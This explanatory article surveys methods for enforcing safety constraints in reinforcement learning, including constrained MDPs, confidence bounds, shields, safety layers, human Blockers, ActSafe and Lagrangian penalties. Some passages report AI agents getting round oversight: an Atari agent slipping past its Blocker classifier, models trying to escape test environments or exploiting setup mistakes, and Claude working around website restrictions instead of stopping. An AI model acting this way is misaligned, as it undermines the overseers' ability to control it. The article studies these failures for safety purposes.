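# Enforcing safety constraints in learned models: from safe exploration to application-specific performance limits

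## Background: learned models, exploration and constraints

A safety constraint on a learned model is a limit that a person sets on harmful behaviour, such as how often a delivery robot may hit someone or how often an automated insulin dose may push a patient's blood sugar dangerously low. Learned models get their behaviour from data, so nobody can program the limit into them directly, and researchers have had to find other ways to enforce it. For models that learn by trial and error, researchers at first worked mostly on preventing dangerous actions during training. Some later began to study whether the trained model will stay within the limit once people use it, and how sure anyone can be of that from a finite amount of data.

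### Models, policies and rewards

A learned model is a rule that an algorithm picks from a large set of candidates because it does well on data. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) describes almost all of machine learning as an algorithm searching a set Θ of possible solutions for the solution θ with the highest score f(θ), where f is called the objective function. Suppose a warehouse wants to use a delivery's distance to predict how many minutes it will take. Each θ is then one formula for turning metres into minutes, and f might be minus the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between predicted and actual times.

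Some models have to act instead of predict. They follow a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning methods learn a policy from the consequences of actions. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes a loop in which an agent chooses an action, the environment (everything outside the agent) responds, and the agent uses what it observes to choose again. A number called the reward measures how well the task is going, and the aim is to find a policy that maximizes the total reward, even if some steps earn little.

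An invented example will be useful from here on. A robot carries parcels across a warehouse floor where people also work. It earns one point for each delivery and loses a small fraction of a point for each second on the way. The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of

- a set of states, here the robot's position, speed and load and the whereabouts of the people;
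- a set of actions, here steering, accelerating and braking;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function r(s, a);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the chances for the next state depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. This is why speed has to be part of the state: position alone does not settle whether the robot can stop in time. As for discounting, Murphy's example has γ = 0.99, so that a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, a mild push towards finishing sooner. The quantity to maximise is the expected return of the policy π,

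J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where t counts the steps and E is the average over everything random, including the policy's own choices and the movements of the people on the floor.

### Why learning needs exploration

If the engineers knew all the transition probabilities and rewards, and the warehouse were small enough, they could compute the best policy before the robot moved. Usually they know neither, and the robot has to learn by trial and error. A gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts faces a simpler version of this problem. She must play each machine for a while to learn which is best, and every play on a poor machine costs her money. A robot that always takes the best route it knows so far will never discover that another aisle is quicker.

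In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues define exploration as taking actions that do not seem ideal given current information but help the agent learn about its environment. This is risky because the agent does not understand the consequences of these actions well. Epsilon-greedy, a common exploration method, takes a random action with some small probability at every step, so a robot using it is as likely to act randomly in front of a person as in an empty aisle. More sophisticated methods are not necessarily safer. Amodei and colleagues suspect that exploring according to a coherent plan could do more harm than scattered random moves, because the agent would keep following a bad plan.

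In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei attributed most of the successes of reinforcement learning up to then to simulators, where an agent can try anything without meaningful consequences. They expected training to move into the real world because people and other complicated systems are difficult to simulate. This is why there is interest in safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without taking unacceptable actions.

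### Costs and the constrained problem

One way to keep a robot from hitting people is to take away points for each collision, but Ray and colleagues object that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training starts. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns that a collision is sometimes worth the time it saves. If it is too large, the robot may learn nothing useful and avoid collisions by never leaving its charging station.

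They prefer to keep harm in a separate account. A cost c(s, a) is a number that records harm or unsafe behaviour, here 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a person chooses a limit d on it. The result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem as

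maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d. If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost function and limit.

The limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet it and still cause collisions. Suppose the robot can go through the packing area, which saves a minute but leads to a collision on 3 trips in 1,000, or take the long way round, which never does. With γ = 1, J_c is the expected number of collisions per trip. If d = 0.001, the best policy goes through the packing area with probability 1/3, because a third of 0.003 is 0.001. Kushwaha and colleagues note that optimal policies for CMDPs may have to randomise in this way. This policy is the correct solution to the problem as written, but a warehouse manager might well object that the robot uses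 its whole allowance of collisions to save time.

Always going through the packing area would earn even more reward but break the limit. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, call such policies "tempting". They make the constrained problem hard, because without them an algorithm could ignore the cost, maximise the reward, and still stay within the limit. The most common limit is on expected total cost, but researchers have also studied limits on the cost of each step, on the probability that the total cost exceeds some amount, and on the average cost of the worst few per cent of outcomes.

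### True values, estimates and confidence bounds

Nobody can observe J_c(π). It is an average over all the trips the robot might ever make, and the engineers only see the trips it has made. Thomas and colleagues make the same point about the objective function f. For the delivery-time model, the true mean squared error is E[(θ(X) − Y)²], where X is the distance and Y the actual time of a delivery drawn at random. What the algorithm has to work with is the sample version,

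(1/m) Σ (θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

computed from m recorded deliveries. The two can differ a good deal, especially when m is small or the event of interest is rare.

Suppose the finished robot makes 2,000 test trips and has one collision. The estimated rate is 0.5 per 1,000 trips, half the manager's limit. That estimate alone is weak evidence that the robot meets the limit, because a robot with a true rate of 2 per 1,000, double the limit, would have at most one collision in 2,000 trips about one time in eleven.

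An upper confidence bound deals with this by adding a margin to the estimate. The engineers choose a failure probability δ, say 0.05, and compute from the sample a number that will fall below the true value with probability at most δ. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use a bound based on Student's t distribution:

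U = (sample average) + t × s / √m.

Here s is the sample standard deviation, a measure of how much the results vary from trip to trip, and t is a factor that depends on δ and m, about 1.65 for 95% confidence and a large sample. One collision in 2,000 trips gives U ≈ 1.3 per 1,000, which is over the limit even though the estimate is well under it. Four collisions in 10,000 trips give an estimate of 0.4 and U ≈ 0.73, which is within the limit. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many trips.

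This bound is exact only if the sample average follows a normal distribution, which Chittepu and colleagues consider a reasonable approximation for large samples. The approximation is poor for rare events. After ten trips without a collision, s is zero, so U is also zero, and the formula implies that the robot never collides. For collisions, it makes more sense to count directly. A robot whose true rate is exactly 1 per 1,000 trips completes n trips without a collision with probability 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 2,995. So it takes roughly 3,000 collision-free trips to support the claim "at most one collision per 1,000 trips, with 95% confidence". Chittepu and colleagues also mention Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution whose values lie within known bounds, but using it to support the same claim would require about 1.5 million collision-free trips. All of these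 calculations assume that the trips are independent and that future trips will resemble the tested ones.

According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a 2016 guide to misinterpretations, the 95% refers to how often intervals from very many studies would contain the true value if all the assumptions behind them were correct. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the true collision rate lies below the engineers' bound of 0.73 per 1,000. The true rate is a fixed number that either lies below that bound or doesn't. Researchers make this mistake too. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* quotes a 1999 study that presented a statement about where the true mean "is likely to reside" as the correct interpretation.

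A valid 95% procedure limits how often unsafe designs pass, but the share of approved designs that are safe also depends on how good the designs were to begin with. If a company tests 1,000 robot designs that all exceed the limit, the procedure may still pass up to about 50 of them, all unsafe.

### Two questions about one robot

The manager can now ask whether the robot hits anyone while it is learning and, separately, whether the finished policy stays below one collision per 1,000 trips, with 95% confidence.

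Xu and colleagues draw nearly the same line, between "safe exploration" and "safe deployment". Training produces a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, π_K, each a revision of the one before. Safe exploration requires every one of them to respect the limit, because the robot drives around under each in turn. Safe deployment requires it only of the policy that training finally returns. The manager's question about the finished policy adds a confidence level, and Thomas and colleagues give the general form:

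Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data, a(D) is the model that algorithm a returns from D, and g measures undesirable behaviour, with values of zero or less being acceptable. In this framework, the user defines g. For the robot, g is the true collision rate minus 0.001, and δ is 0.05.

For learning agents, safety long meant mainly avoiding harm during learning. Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of the problems in their 2016 list. Researchers were also concerned with finished policies, but statistical guarantees about them, with a stated confidence, are newer. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) traces these guarantees from work on high-confidence policy improvement in 2015 to a framework for user-specified constraints in 2019. Altman's constrained problem, which limits a policy's expected cost regardless of how it was learned, is older than both. In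 a 2022 survey of the algorithms, Xu and colleagues found less literature on safe exploration than on safe deployment, which they attributed to safe exploration being harder. Kushwaha and colleagues define the field's goal as satisfying constraints during both training and deployment.

A method can prevent accidents during training without producing a safe policy, and the reverse is also possible. If the robot learns entirely from records of carts that people drove, it hits nobody during training because it does not move. Yet Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that policies learned from fixed records are often either unsafe or overly cautious, partly because the records do not match the conditions that the new policy meets. A supervisor who walks behind the robot and presses the emergency stop whenever someone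 steps into its path also prevents collisions during training, but the robot may never learn to brake for people because the supervisor always stops it first.

A model can also be unsafe during training and still pass its final test. Most algorithms that learn by acting in the environment do not guarantee that they will respect the constraint while they learn, and Wachi and colleagues warn that they may take many unsafe actions before they settle on a good policy. For example, a robot could injure forty people in its first month, then improve and pass a test of 3,000 trips without injuring anyone. For this reason, Ray and colleagues recommend separately reporting the finished policy's task performance, its compliance with the limits, and the average cost over all of training.

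Testing the finished policy can also put people at risk. If the 3,000 trips take place on the real warehouse floor and the policy's true collision rate is one in 100, it will first hit someone, on average, on about its hundredth trip. The engineers would then have their answer, but someone would have been injured. They therefore have a strong reason to use a simulator or records gathered under an older policy instead, though a bound computed from either source applies to the real floor only under further assumptions.

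## Keeping a learning agent from unsafe actions

Keeping a robot from taking unacceptable actions while it learns requires first defining which actions are unacceptable. Researchers have done this in different ways, and one definition may forbid an action that another allows.

### What counts as unsafe

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) wanted to improve the control of industrial plants without damaging them. They call a step from one state to the next fatal if its reward falls below a threshold τ. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal step will never follow. A state is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe. These labels follow from the reward, although Ray and colleagues later summarised the method as people labelling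 states "safe" or "unsafe". The agent must never enter a supercritical state, so it has to avoid some states even though no fatal step has occurred yet.

Their simulated gas turbine has many such states. More fuel means more power, but it also makes the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. The controller can change the fuel level, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.05 per step, and each step multiplies the humming by twice the new fuel level. If the fuel level starts at 0.95 and the controller cuts it at every step, the humming still grows almost eighteenfold before the level reaches 0.5, so it may be too late to prevent damage by the time the reward looks bad.

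Hans and colleagues estimate, for each untried action, the lowest reward that would follow if a backup policy took over immediately afterwards. The backup can be an existing controller that is safe but inefficient. In one experiment, it added fuel at levels up to 0.4 and cut it above that. The agent explored outwards from its starting state without taking a fatal step, and the policies learned from its data earned an average reward of at least 1.164, compared with 1.166 for the best possible policy. In another experiment, the backup policy came from 324 steps that a teacher demonstrated. This backup was poorer, so the agent rejected actions that were safe and explored less.

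Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety for whole policies because, they argue, sets of safe states and actions are not enough. In one of their examples, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state, but one can return to the start with probability 0.8 while the other is certain to end up in a state it cannot leave. Under their definition, the user picks a home state and a probability p, and a policy is safe if the agent, recalled at a random time, can return home with probability at least p. A helicopter learning to fly, for example, would have to be able to land whenever the experimenters decided to stop. Moldovan and Abbeel do not require p = 1, because in most environments there is always a tiny chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks the machine.

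The definition also requires a single return policy that works well enough across all the possibilities, because a way back can exist without the agent knowing which one it is. For example, a robot might go through a one-way door into a room with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, with no information about which is which. A way back exists, but the robot would find it only half the time. Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for the general case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead impose a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, and accept that the agent will pass up some safe routes.

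They tested this on a simulated rover, using real elevation data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees, so craters were easy to enter and hard to leave. In a 15,000-step run with ordinary exploration, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, where it could see nothing new. It reduced the entropy of the height map, a measure of remaining uncertainty, by 3,214. The reduction was 7,680 with p = 0.98, 12,660 with p = 0.90, and 35,975 with p = 0.70. Even the most cautious of these settings, p = 0.98, therefore reduced entropy more than twice as much as exploring without caution.

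Ray and colleagues accept reversibility as a rule of thumb for some robots but consider it irrelevant to many other problems, because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones, a point they credit to Pecka and Svoboda (2014). If the state records where every parcel is, the rule forbids the warehouse robot from doing its job of loading parcels onto departing trucks. The rule is also too lenient if the state does not record injuries, because a robot that knocks somebody over and drives home then counts as having returned to its starting state.

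*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field broadly, to include constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", and sorts methods by what they change. Some change what the agent optimises, for example by maximising the worst-case return, penalising variance or adding a constraint. Others keep the objective but change how the agent explores, either by giving it outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice, or by guiding it with a measure of risk. The survey repeats a 1994 example by Heger in which one policy earns about 311 on average but sometimes only 44, while another always earns about 310. Maximising the average return selects the first policy, whereas maximising the worst case selects the second, which gives up about one point on average to avoid the low returns. However, the survey also cites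 experiments in which a worst-case learner became extremely pessimistic.

A new objective does not prevent accidents if the agent must have accidents to learn what the objective penalises. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues therefore emphasise predicting which actions are dangerous without trying them. A little prior knowledge can be enough, just as someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. Engineers often build in such knowledge by hand, for instance by programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* accepts that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. Designers are unlikely to foresee every possible failure of an agent that runs a power grid, so the paper calls for more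 principled methods. It mentions letting the agent explore freely where it can recover from any mistake and having a person check risky actions, among others.

All the methods below need some knowledge of what is dangerous before learning starts. They differ in what that knowledge is and in what happens when it is wrong.

### A safe set that grows

Suppose the warehouse engineers want the robot to drive faster, but its stopping distance must stay below one metre. They know that 1.0 metre per second is safe. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, is meant for problems like this. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted value μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every setting x. The uncertainty is small near settings that the engineers have already tried and grows with distance from them. A setting counts as safe only if even the unfavourable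 end of the range is acceptable:

μ(x) + βσ(x) ≤ limit,

where the number β determines how wide the range is.

For example, after some runs at 1.0 m/s, the model might predict a stopping distance of 0.6 ± 0.2 metres at 1.2 m/s and 0.8 ± 0.5 metres at 1.5 m/s. The robot may try 1.2 m/s, where the upper bound is 0.8 metres, but not 1.5 m/s, where it is 1.3 metres. If the runs at 1.2 m/s go as predicted, the margin at 1.5 m/s might shrink to 0.15 metres. That would lower the bound to 0.95 metres, and the robot could then try 1.5 m/s. SafeOpt repeats this process, each time choosing between settings that could be the best and settings whose results could enlarge the safe set.

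In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real four-propeller drone. They started with a controller that flew safely but poorly, and required every new one to perform above a threshold with high probability. They report that the method found better settings quickly and safely, without human intervention.

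The engineers must know at least one safe setting at the start and roughly how smooth the unknown function is. The smoothness determines how much they can infer from a run at one speed about another. If the model assumes that grip changes gradually but the tyres suddenly lose grip above 1.3 m/s, the computed margin will be too narrow, and the robot will make an unsafe run that the algorithm approved. If the model assumes too little smoothness, the safe set grows slowly or stops growing. If the best speed lies beyond a range of dangerous ones, SafeOpt will not reach it, because it would have to cross that range first.

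*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends the idea to an agent that moves from state to state, such as a rover on an unknown map. The rover could reach a safe spot that it cannot safely leave, so the method, like Moldovan and Abbeel's, also requires that it can get back. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticises SafeOpt for expanding the safe set in all directions, including ones already known to be worse. In its experiments, which include tuning a simulated drone, methods that directed their exploration did better.

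### A shield from a rule and a model

Engineers can sometimes write down exactly what must never happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to turn such a rule into a shield, a small program between the agent and its environment that stops actions that could break the rule.

Their example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to save energy. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues write these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. One part reads

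G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close),

where G means "always" and each X means "one second later". If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that.

The shield comes out of a calculation that takes place before any learning:

1. A program translates the rule into an automaton, a diagram of states that keeps track of whether the system has obeyed the rule so far.
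2. The engineers write a second automaton, the abstraction, which lists everything the tank might do. It needs no probabilities, only the possible flows.
3. The program combines the two into a game. The environment picks any inflow and outflow that the abstraction allows, and the controller answers with an action. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
4. It then computes the winning region, the states from which the controller can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does.

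During learning, the shield allows only actions that are sure to lead into the winning region. For the tank, the agent may not open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second add 6 litres, so opening at 94 could fill the tank to 100. The agent also may not close the valve below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty the tank. Both limits follow from the rule and the flow rates, so nobody has to set them by hand. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then force a violation, so it is no stricter than necessary.

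The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can wait for the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. With replacement, the designers must decide what reward to assign to the agent's original choice. They can penalize it or give it the reward earned by the safe action that replaced it. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that neither option guarantees a final policy free of unsafe actions, so the shield must stay in place after training to block any that remain.

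The shield guarantees safety only in environments that match the abstraction. If the pipe can actually deliver 3 litres per second, the shield will still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank may overflow. Because the guarantee covers only matching environments, the construction has a special state for behaviour that the abstraction rules out, and reaching it counts as a win for the controller. From then on, the shield permits every action. An engineer can guard against this by assuming a wider range of flows, but the shield will then block more actions, and if the range is wide enough, it may have none left to allow.

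### Replacing an action with the nearest safe one

Shields in this form suit agents with a short list of actions, but a robot that can choose any speed and steering angle has infinitely many. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) correct such actions with a formula that uses a model learned from data.

They assume that a sensor reports some quantity z that must stay below a limit C, such as a temperature or a position. A small neural network learns how sensitive z is to the action in each state. If k(s) is that sensitivity, the predicted value after one step is

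z(s′) ≈ z(s) + k(s)·a.

When the policy proposes an action a, a "safety layer" looks for the closest action whose predicted z is within the limit. Because the prediction is linear in a, the answer takes only a few lines of arithmetic:

λ = max(0, (k·a + z − C) / (k·k)), a* = a − λk.

If the predicted value for the proposed action is within C, λ is zero and the action is unchanged. Otherwise the correction is just large enough to bring the prediction down to C. Suppose the warehouse robot is 9.2 metres along an aisle and must not go past 9.5. A step lasts half a second, so k = 0.5, and the policy proposes 1 metre per second, which would take the robot to 9.7 metres. Then λ = 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8, and the robot drives at 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 metres per second, which takes it to 9.5.

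Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two of them the agent had to steer a ball towards a moving target without leaving a box, and in the other two it had to fly a spaceship to a target without touching the walls. They ran each task with ten random seeds, and the agent with the safety layer never broke a constraint. Without the layer, many episodes ended in a violation, and penalizing the agent for getting near the walls did not eliminate violations at any of the six distances they tried. In the spaceship tasks, the agent with the layer was also the only one that learned to reach the target, because the others kept crashing before they found it.

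Zero violations is a striking result, but two things made it easier to achieve. First, the count excludes the episodes used to train the network. Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task and stopped each one if it broke a constraint. They say that in a real plant a cautious backup controller would take over before any harm was done, so engineers still need such a controller or suitable old records. Second, the layer had a safety margin. The ball could move between 0 and 1 in each direction, and the layer was designed to keep it between 0.1 and 0.9.

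The margin is there because the network predicts only one step ahead. A heavily loaded robot that needs three metres to stop gets no correction until its next step would cross the boundary, and by then it cannot stop in time. Dalal and colleagues say their method is for systems where an adjustment in one step or a few is enough. The simple formula also assumes that at most one constraint matters at a time. With a person on either side of the robot, steering away from one may mean steering into the other. Variety in the training actions also mattered more than a low average prediction error. When Dalal and colleagues trained the network on episodes that each repeated a single random action, its predictions became more accurate but the safety layer performed worse, a result they found counter-intuitive.

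### A person who blocks, and a classifier that takes over

People often recognise a dangerous action that they could not describe in a rule. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a human watch every frame while an agent learned to play an Atari game, which they slowed down so that the human could keep up. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the human substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a classifier, the "Blocker", on the human's decisions and set it to block too much rather than too little. The Blocker then replaced the human for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

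Atari games have no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues chose one outcome in each of three games to count as catastrophic: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. The goal was zero catastrophes. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. Blocking unsafe actions prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and in Road Runner it reduced the rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001.

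An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker did much worse. An agent in this game can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. The Blocker prevented this until, after 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen into the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data contained nothing like this, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. The agent had found the gap by trying things at random, without any notion of deception, and kept using it because it was rewarded. A classifier that does well on an agent's past behaviour can therefore fail on new behaviour that the agent learns in response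 to it.

The Blocker, like the shield, has to stay on, because the agents did not learn to be safe by themselves. After mastering Pong, an agent still attempted a catastrophic action in roughly one episode in a hundred. The attempts stopped completely only when Saunders and colleagues turned off both further learning and randomness in the choice of actions, and they concluded that the agent was forgetting what it had learned about avoiding them.

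The method depends on a person who sees danger coming and has time to avert it. Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. They also worked out what the person's time would cost:

time = (seconds per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed for training).

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per unsafe action × 120 examples, or a little over four hours. Unsafe actions were this frequent because an untrained agent makes mistakes constantly. An agent that had already learned to avoid the danger might attempt an unsafe action once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. Training a Blocker therefore takes longer when the agent is more careful to begin with, unless someone finds a way to make its mistakes appear sooner.

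### ActSafe and newer work

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts from two criticisms of these methods. Keeping an explicit safe set, as SafeOpt does, works for controllers with a few parameters but not for large neural networks. Filters such as the safety layer can be added to any learning algorithm, but they can make exploration arbitrarily bad because they correct actions without considering what the agent still needs to learn.

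Their algorithm, ActSafe, learns a model of the environment's dynamics and keeps track of how uncertain it is. After each episode, there is a set of models that the data have not ruled out. When ActSafe checks a policy for safety, it uses the worst of them:

max over plausible models f of J_c(π, f) ≤ d,

where J_c is the expected total cost and d the limit. When it chooses among the policies that pass, it is optimistic. It picks the policy that, under some plausible model, would lead through the situations where the model is least certain. If the robot may need anywhere from one to three metres to brake on a wet floor, ActSafe assumes three when it decides how close the robot may get to people. It also has a reason to send the robot to a wet patch where nobody is standing. Each such trip narrows the range of plausible models, so more policies pass the safety check. After a fixed number of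 episodes, the algorithm stops exploring for its own sake and maximises the reward.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy ActSafe runs keeps its expected cost within d, and that after finitely many episodes it finds a policy close to the best one it can safely reach. They assume a starting set of safe policies and smooth dynamics, much as SafeOpt does. The guarantee covers only expected cost, and the proof's bound on the number of episodes is very large for long tasks. The bound grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more.

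In tests with a Gaussian process on two standard control problems, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost. A version without the pessimistic check and an existing exploration algorithm that ignores safety both incurred costs. Both also ended up with a higher reward than ActSafe, whose caution seems to have reduced its reward.

The harder tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and costs, and the agent had to learn from camera images. Gaussian processes cannot easily handle images, so As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks, which the proof does not cover. Because an untrained network cannot predict which actions are unsafe, they gave every algorithm a warm-up of 200,000 steps, less than 5% of all the data, in which safety did not count. After that, ActSafe broke the constraints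 much less often than the algorithms they compared it with, but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. The warm-up serves the same purpose as Dalal and colleagues' random episodes, and As and colleagues suggest supervising it in practice.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a trusted policy and calibrates how far a new one may depart from it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) returns to human intervention, which is still a common way of training physical robots. In most such systems, the operator has to watch the robot, decide when to take over, and steer it out of trouble. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second agent, which learns alongside the robot's policy and also decides when to hand back control. A human can still override both. This should reduce the hours of human oversight that worried Saunders and colleagues, but the second agent also makes mistakes while it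 learns, so someone still has to be there to catch them.

Language models that act as agents have brought a similar problem outside training. They act through tool calls, which are requests to run a program or open a web page. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for a model trying to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This resembles the system Saunders and colleagues built for Atari, and it will likewise miss whatever the classifier does not recognise. In a review of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic also found that models had made use of mistakes people had made in setting up the test environments, though no outside systems were compromised.

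In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reports that its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations in response. The incidents happened during evaluations and internal use, not during training, so a safeguard active only in training would not have stopped them.

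## Training under a constraint: penalties that adjust themselves

Shields, safety layers and Blockers have to stay on after training because the underlying policy may never learn to act safely by itself. Constrained training instead tries to produce a policy whose expected cost stays within the limit d, by making that limit part of what the algorithm optimises. It does not block individual actions.

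### Why a fixed penalty is hard to set

The obvious way to discourage collisions is to subtract a fixed number of points for each one. Suppose the warehouse robot loses 0.001 points per second, so the minute it saves by going through the packing area is worth 0.06 points. This shortcut leads to a collision on 3 trips in 1,000, so the two routes are equally good when the penalty is 0.06 / 0.003 = 20 points. At 19 points, the best policy always takes the shortcut and has three times as many collisions as the manager allows, while at 21 points it never takes the shortcut. The manager's limit allows the shortcut on one trip in three, but that mixture is among the best policies only when the penalty is exactly 20, and then always or never taking the shortcut is just as good. The manager also can't calculate this penalty in advance, because it depends on how much time the shortcut saves and how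 dangerous it is, which the robot has yet to find out.

The same sensitivity shows up in experiments. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a safe area narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant earned plenty of reward but spent a great deal of time outside the safe area. With a weight of 5, it mostly stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward.

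The right penalty can also change during training. An ant that can barely walk seldom leaves the safe area, so almost any penalty is enough. Once it learns to run, it can easily leave the area and earn more reward by doing so, and the old penalty may be too small.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates an alternative with a self-driving car that pays a fine for each collision. A person chooses an acceptable collision rate rather than the size of the fine, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

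### The Lagrangian method

The standard way to adjust the fine is much older than machine learning. Write f(θ) for the reward of the policy with parameters θ, and g(θ) for its expected cost minus the limit, so that g(θ) ≤ 0 means the policy is within the limit. The Lagrangian method then solves

max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0 of f(θ) − λg(θ).

The Lagrange multiplier λ acts as the penalty per unit of excess cost. The problem can be viewed as a game in which one player chooses θ to maximize the expression and the other chooses λ to minimize it. If the policy breaks the limit, g is positive, and the second player can make the expression as low as she likes by raising λ. If the policy is strictly within the limit, g is negative, and her best choice is zero because a positive λ would raise the expression. The first player therefore does best by choosing the policy with the highest reward among those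 that respect the limit, which is the original problem.

A small example shows how λ finds its value. Suppose we want to maximise 2x − x² with x ≤ 0.5. Without the limit, the best choice would be x = 1. The Lagrangian is

2x − x² − λ(x − 0.5).

The slope of the penalized objective in x is 2 − 2x − λ, which is zero at x = 1 − λ/2. If λ = 0.5, the best x is 0.75, which exceeds the limit of 0.5. If λ = 2, the best x is 0, which is needlessly low. Only λ = 1 gives x = 0.5, where the original objective is 0.75. The multiplier also measures how much the objective would gain from a slightly looser limit. Relaxing the limit from 0.5 to 0.51 would raise the objective by about 0.01, or λ times the change. For the warehouse robot, λ settles at 20 because each extra permitted collision saves time worth 20 points.

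In practice, an algorithm does not know the right λ and searches for it while it trains the policy. After each batch of experience, it estimates the expected cost J_c and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_c − d)),

where K sets how fast λ moves. The penalty rises as long as the policy costs too much and falls when there is room to spare.

### Why the penalty overshoots

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, studied a weakness of this rule. The final policy usually stays within the limit, but many of the policies during training do not, because λ adjusts late and then too much.

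The small example behaves the same way. In it, x starts at 0 and moves by a quarter of the slope at each step, while λ starts at 0 and moves with K = 1. The "damped" columns of the table use a modified rule that also depends on the current excess.

| Step | x, standard rule | λ, standard rule | x, damped | λ, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
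| 5 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
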